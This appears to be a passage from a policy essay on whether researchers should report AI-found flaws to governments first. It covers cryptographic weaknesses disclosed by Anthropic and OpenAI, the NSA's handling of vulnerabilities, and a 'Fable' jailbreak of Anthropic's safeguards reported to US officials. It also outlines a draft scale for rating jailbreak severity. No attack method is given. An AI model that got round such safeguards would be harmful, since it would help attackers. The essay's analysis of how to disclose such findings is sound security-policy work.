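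Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source on December 5. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the US government. They had since consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

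The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot judge how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses or how long the government then waited to warn the public.

Anthropic had handled another cryptographic finding more openly a few days earlier. On November 30 it published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some newer standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared the results with outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security, so publishing it put few people at risk.

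#### The reaction

Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the joint statement, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The companies did not say whether this mathematics was affected, so traders had to guess. Anyone who knew the answer could have profited, which is one more reason to share such a finding with as few people as possible.

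Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the people who know the details have apparently sworn not to reveal them, so everyone else depends on hints. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both main methods behind web encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a tip that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more broadly than most people do. NIST's short statement named no algorithm. Soghoian fears that panic will lead organisations to switch algorithms in a hurry, which would cost more than a planned switch and could take important systems down.

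Others thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the issue a strategic priority rather than an emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

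Withholding the method is easy to defend, because nobody can quickly patch a flaw in mathematics. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. Attackers could use the names to target their own AI models, but administrators could use them to decide what to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA already lists several cryptographic methods to remove, without saying that anyone has broken them, and at least one specialist has used that list to guess which are affected. If those guesses are right, keeping the names secret may soon confuse defenders more than it delays attackers.

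### When to tell a government first

A government is a sensible first recipient when no single owner can fix the flaw. Cursor can change its own product, but nobody owns the mathematics behind web encryption, so browser makers, banks, phone manufacturers and standards bodies all have to replace it. Britain expects even its highest-priority systems to take until the end of 2030, long after the usual disclosure windows of 30 to 90 days would expire. A government can coordinate this work, set deadlines and refuse to buy outdated equipment. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the American call on the day it came out, which suggests that officials had prepared them for it.

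Early notice also makes sense when a flaw threatens critical services, such as hospitals, electricity or payments. Officials can privately warn the operators most at risk, whom a researcher may not know how to reach. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos largely because AI-powered attacks could threaten the financial system. But whether to involve a government should depend on how much the flaw adds to what attackers can already do, so an urgent call to a minister is hard to justify if older models give the same help.

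The third reason to report to a government is that the owner does not answer. A national cybersecurity agency can then act as a coordinator, and Mindgard could have asked one to contact Cursor.

None of these reasons clearly applied to the Fable jailbreak. Anthropic could fix its own safeguards, and Amazon was right to notify it. But Anthropic had received the report at most two days before Jassy spoke to officials. The officials' complaint that Anthropic dismissed the finding would be stronger if the company had been given a reasonable time to respond.

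### The risks of telling a government

#### Secret use

An intelligence agency can use a weakness instead of helping to fix it. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) explains that the NSA can keep a flaw secret to attack other networks, but everyone else then remains exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw. Buchanan describes an American approach called "Nobody But Us", which tries to resolve this conflict by relying on weaknesses that only the United States can exploit. AI makes this approach riskier because others are becoming more likely to find the same weaknesses.

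The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws. The Century Foundation reports that in 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how dangerous the other 9% were. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* describes how NSA tools that later leaked exploited apparently unknown flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Soghoian thinks the procedure probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

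No public evidence shows that the NSA already knew of the December weaknesses or has used them. The agency has urged people to replace the affected cryptography, which has made the weaknesses less useful for future spying, although replacement can't protect messages already recorded. Researchers can reduce the risk of secret use by also telling a civilian agency and agreeing on a date for disclosing the flaw publicly.

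#### A response out of proportion

The government's response to the Fable jailbreak affected hundreds of millions of people. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

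Part of the problem was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic describes it, the scale considers:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can obtain it

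A researcher can already answer these four questions in a report, so that an official who has never seen a jailbreak has something to compare it with. Developers benefit from low scores, so someone independent should check them. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that could help hackers, so testers have another place to go before they contact a government.

A government may also react by restricting research. The NSA told AI laboratories to halt AI-enabled research on encryption, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the same reporting, and the warning in its title helps to explain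 the alarm. But the companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Researchers who expect an order to stop work may also be slower to report what they find.

#### Commercial motives

A company can use a security report to hurt a competitor. Amazon had mixed interests: it stood to lose from the shutdown because, according to GeekWire, it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, but it also develops its own AI models. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials. There is no evidence that any of them acted for commercial reasons, but officials should ask about such interests and have government specialists reproduce the finding before acting on it. Commerce Department specialists later tested Fable's safeguards and, according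 to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had something to gain in December, because a secret discovery makes their models look powerful. The British confirmation makes it much less likely that they exaggerated.

#### Unequal warning between countries

Governments did not all get the same warning, although people everywhere use the same encryption. Britain received details through classified channels that many countries don't have. Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own systems. The June order was also unequal, since it shut out British citizens even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

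A researcher could notify several governments at once, but each additional government could leak the finding or use it for spying. A public warning that leaves out the method is fairer because it reaches every country at the same time. A useful warning also has to identify which systems to replace first, and the December statements gave little guidance on that.
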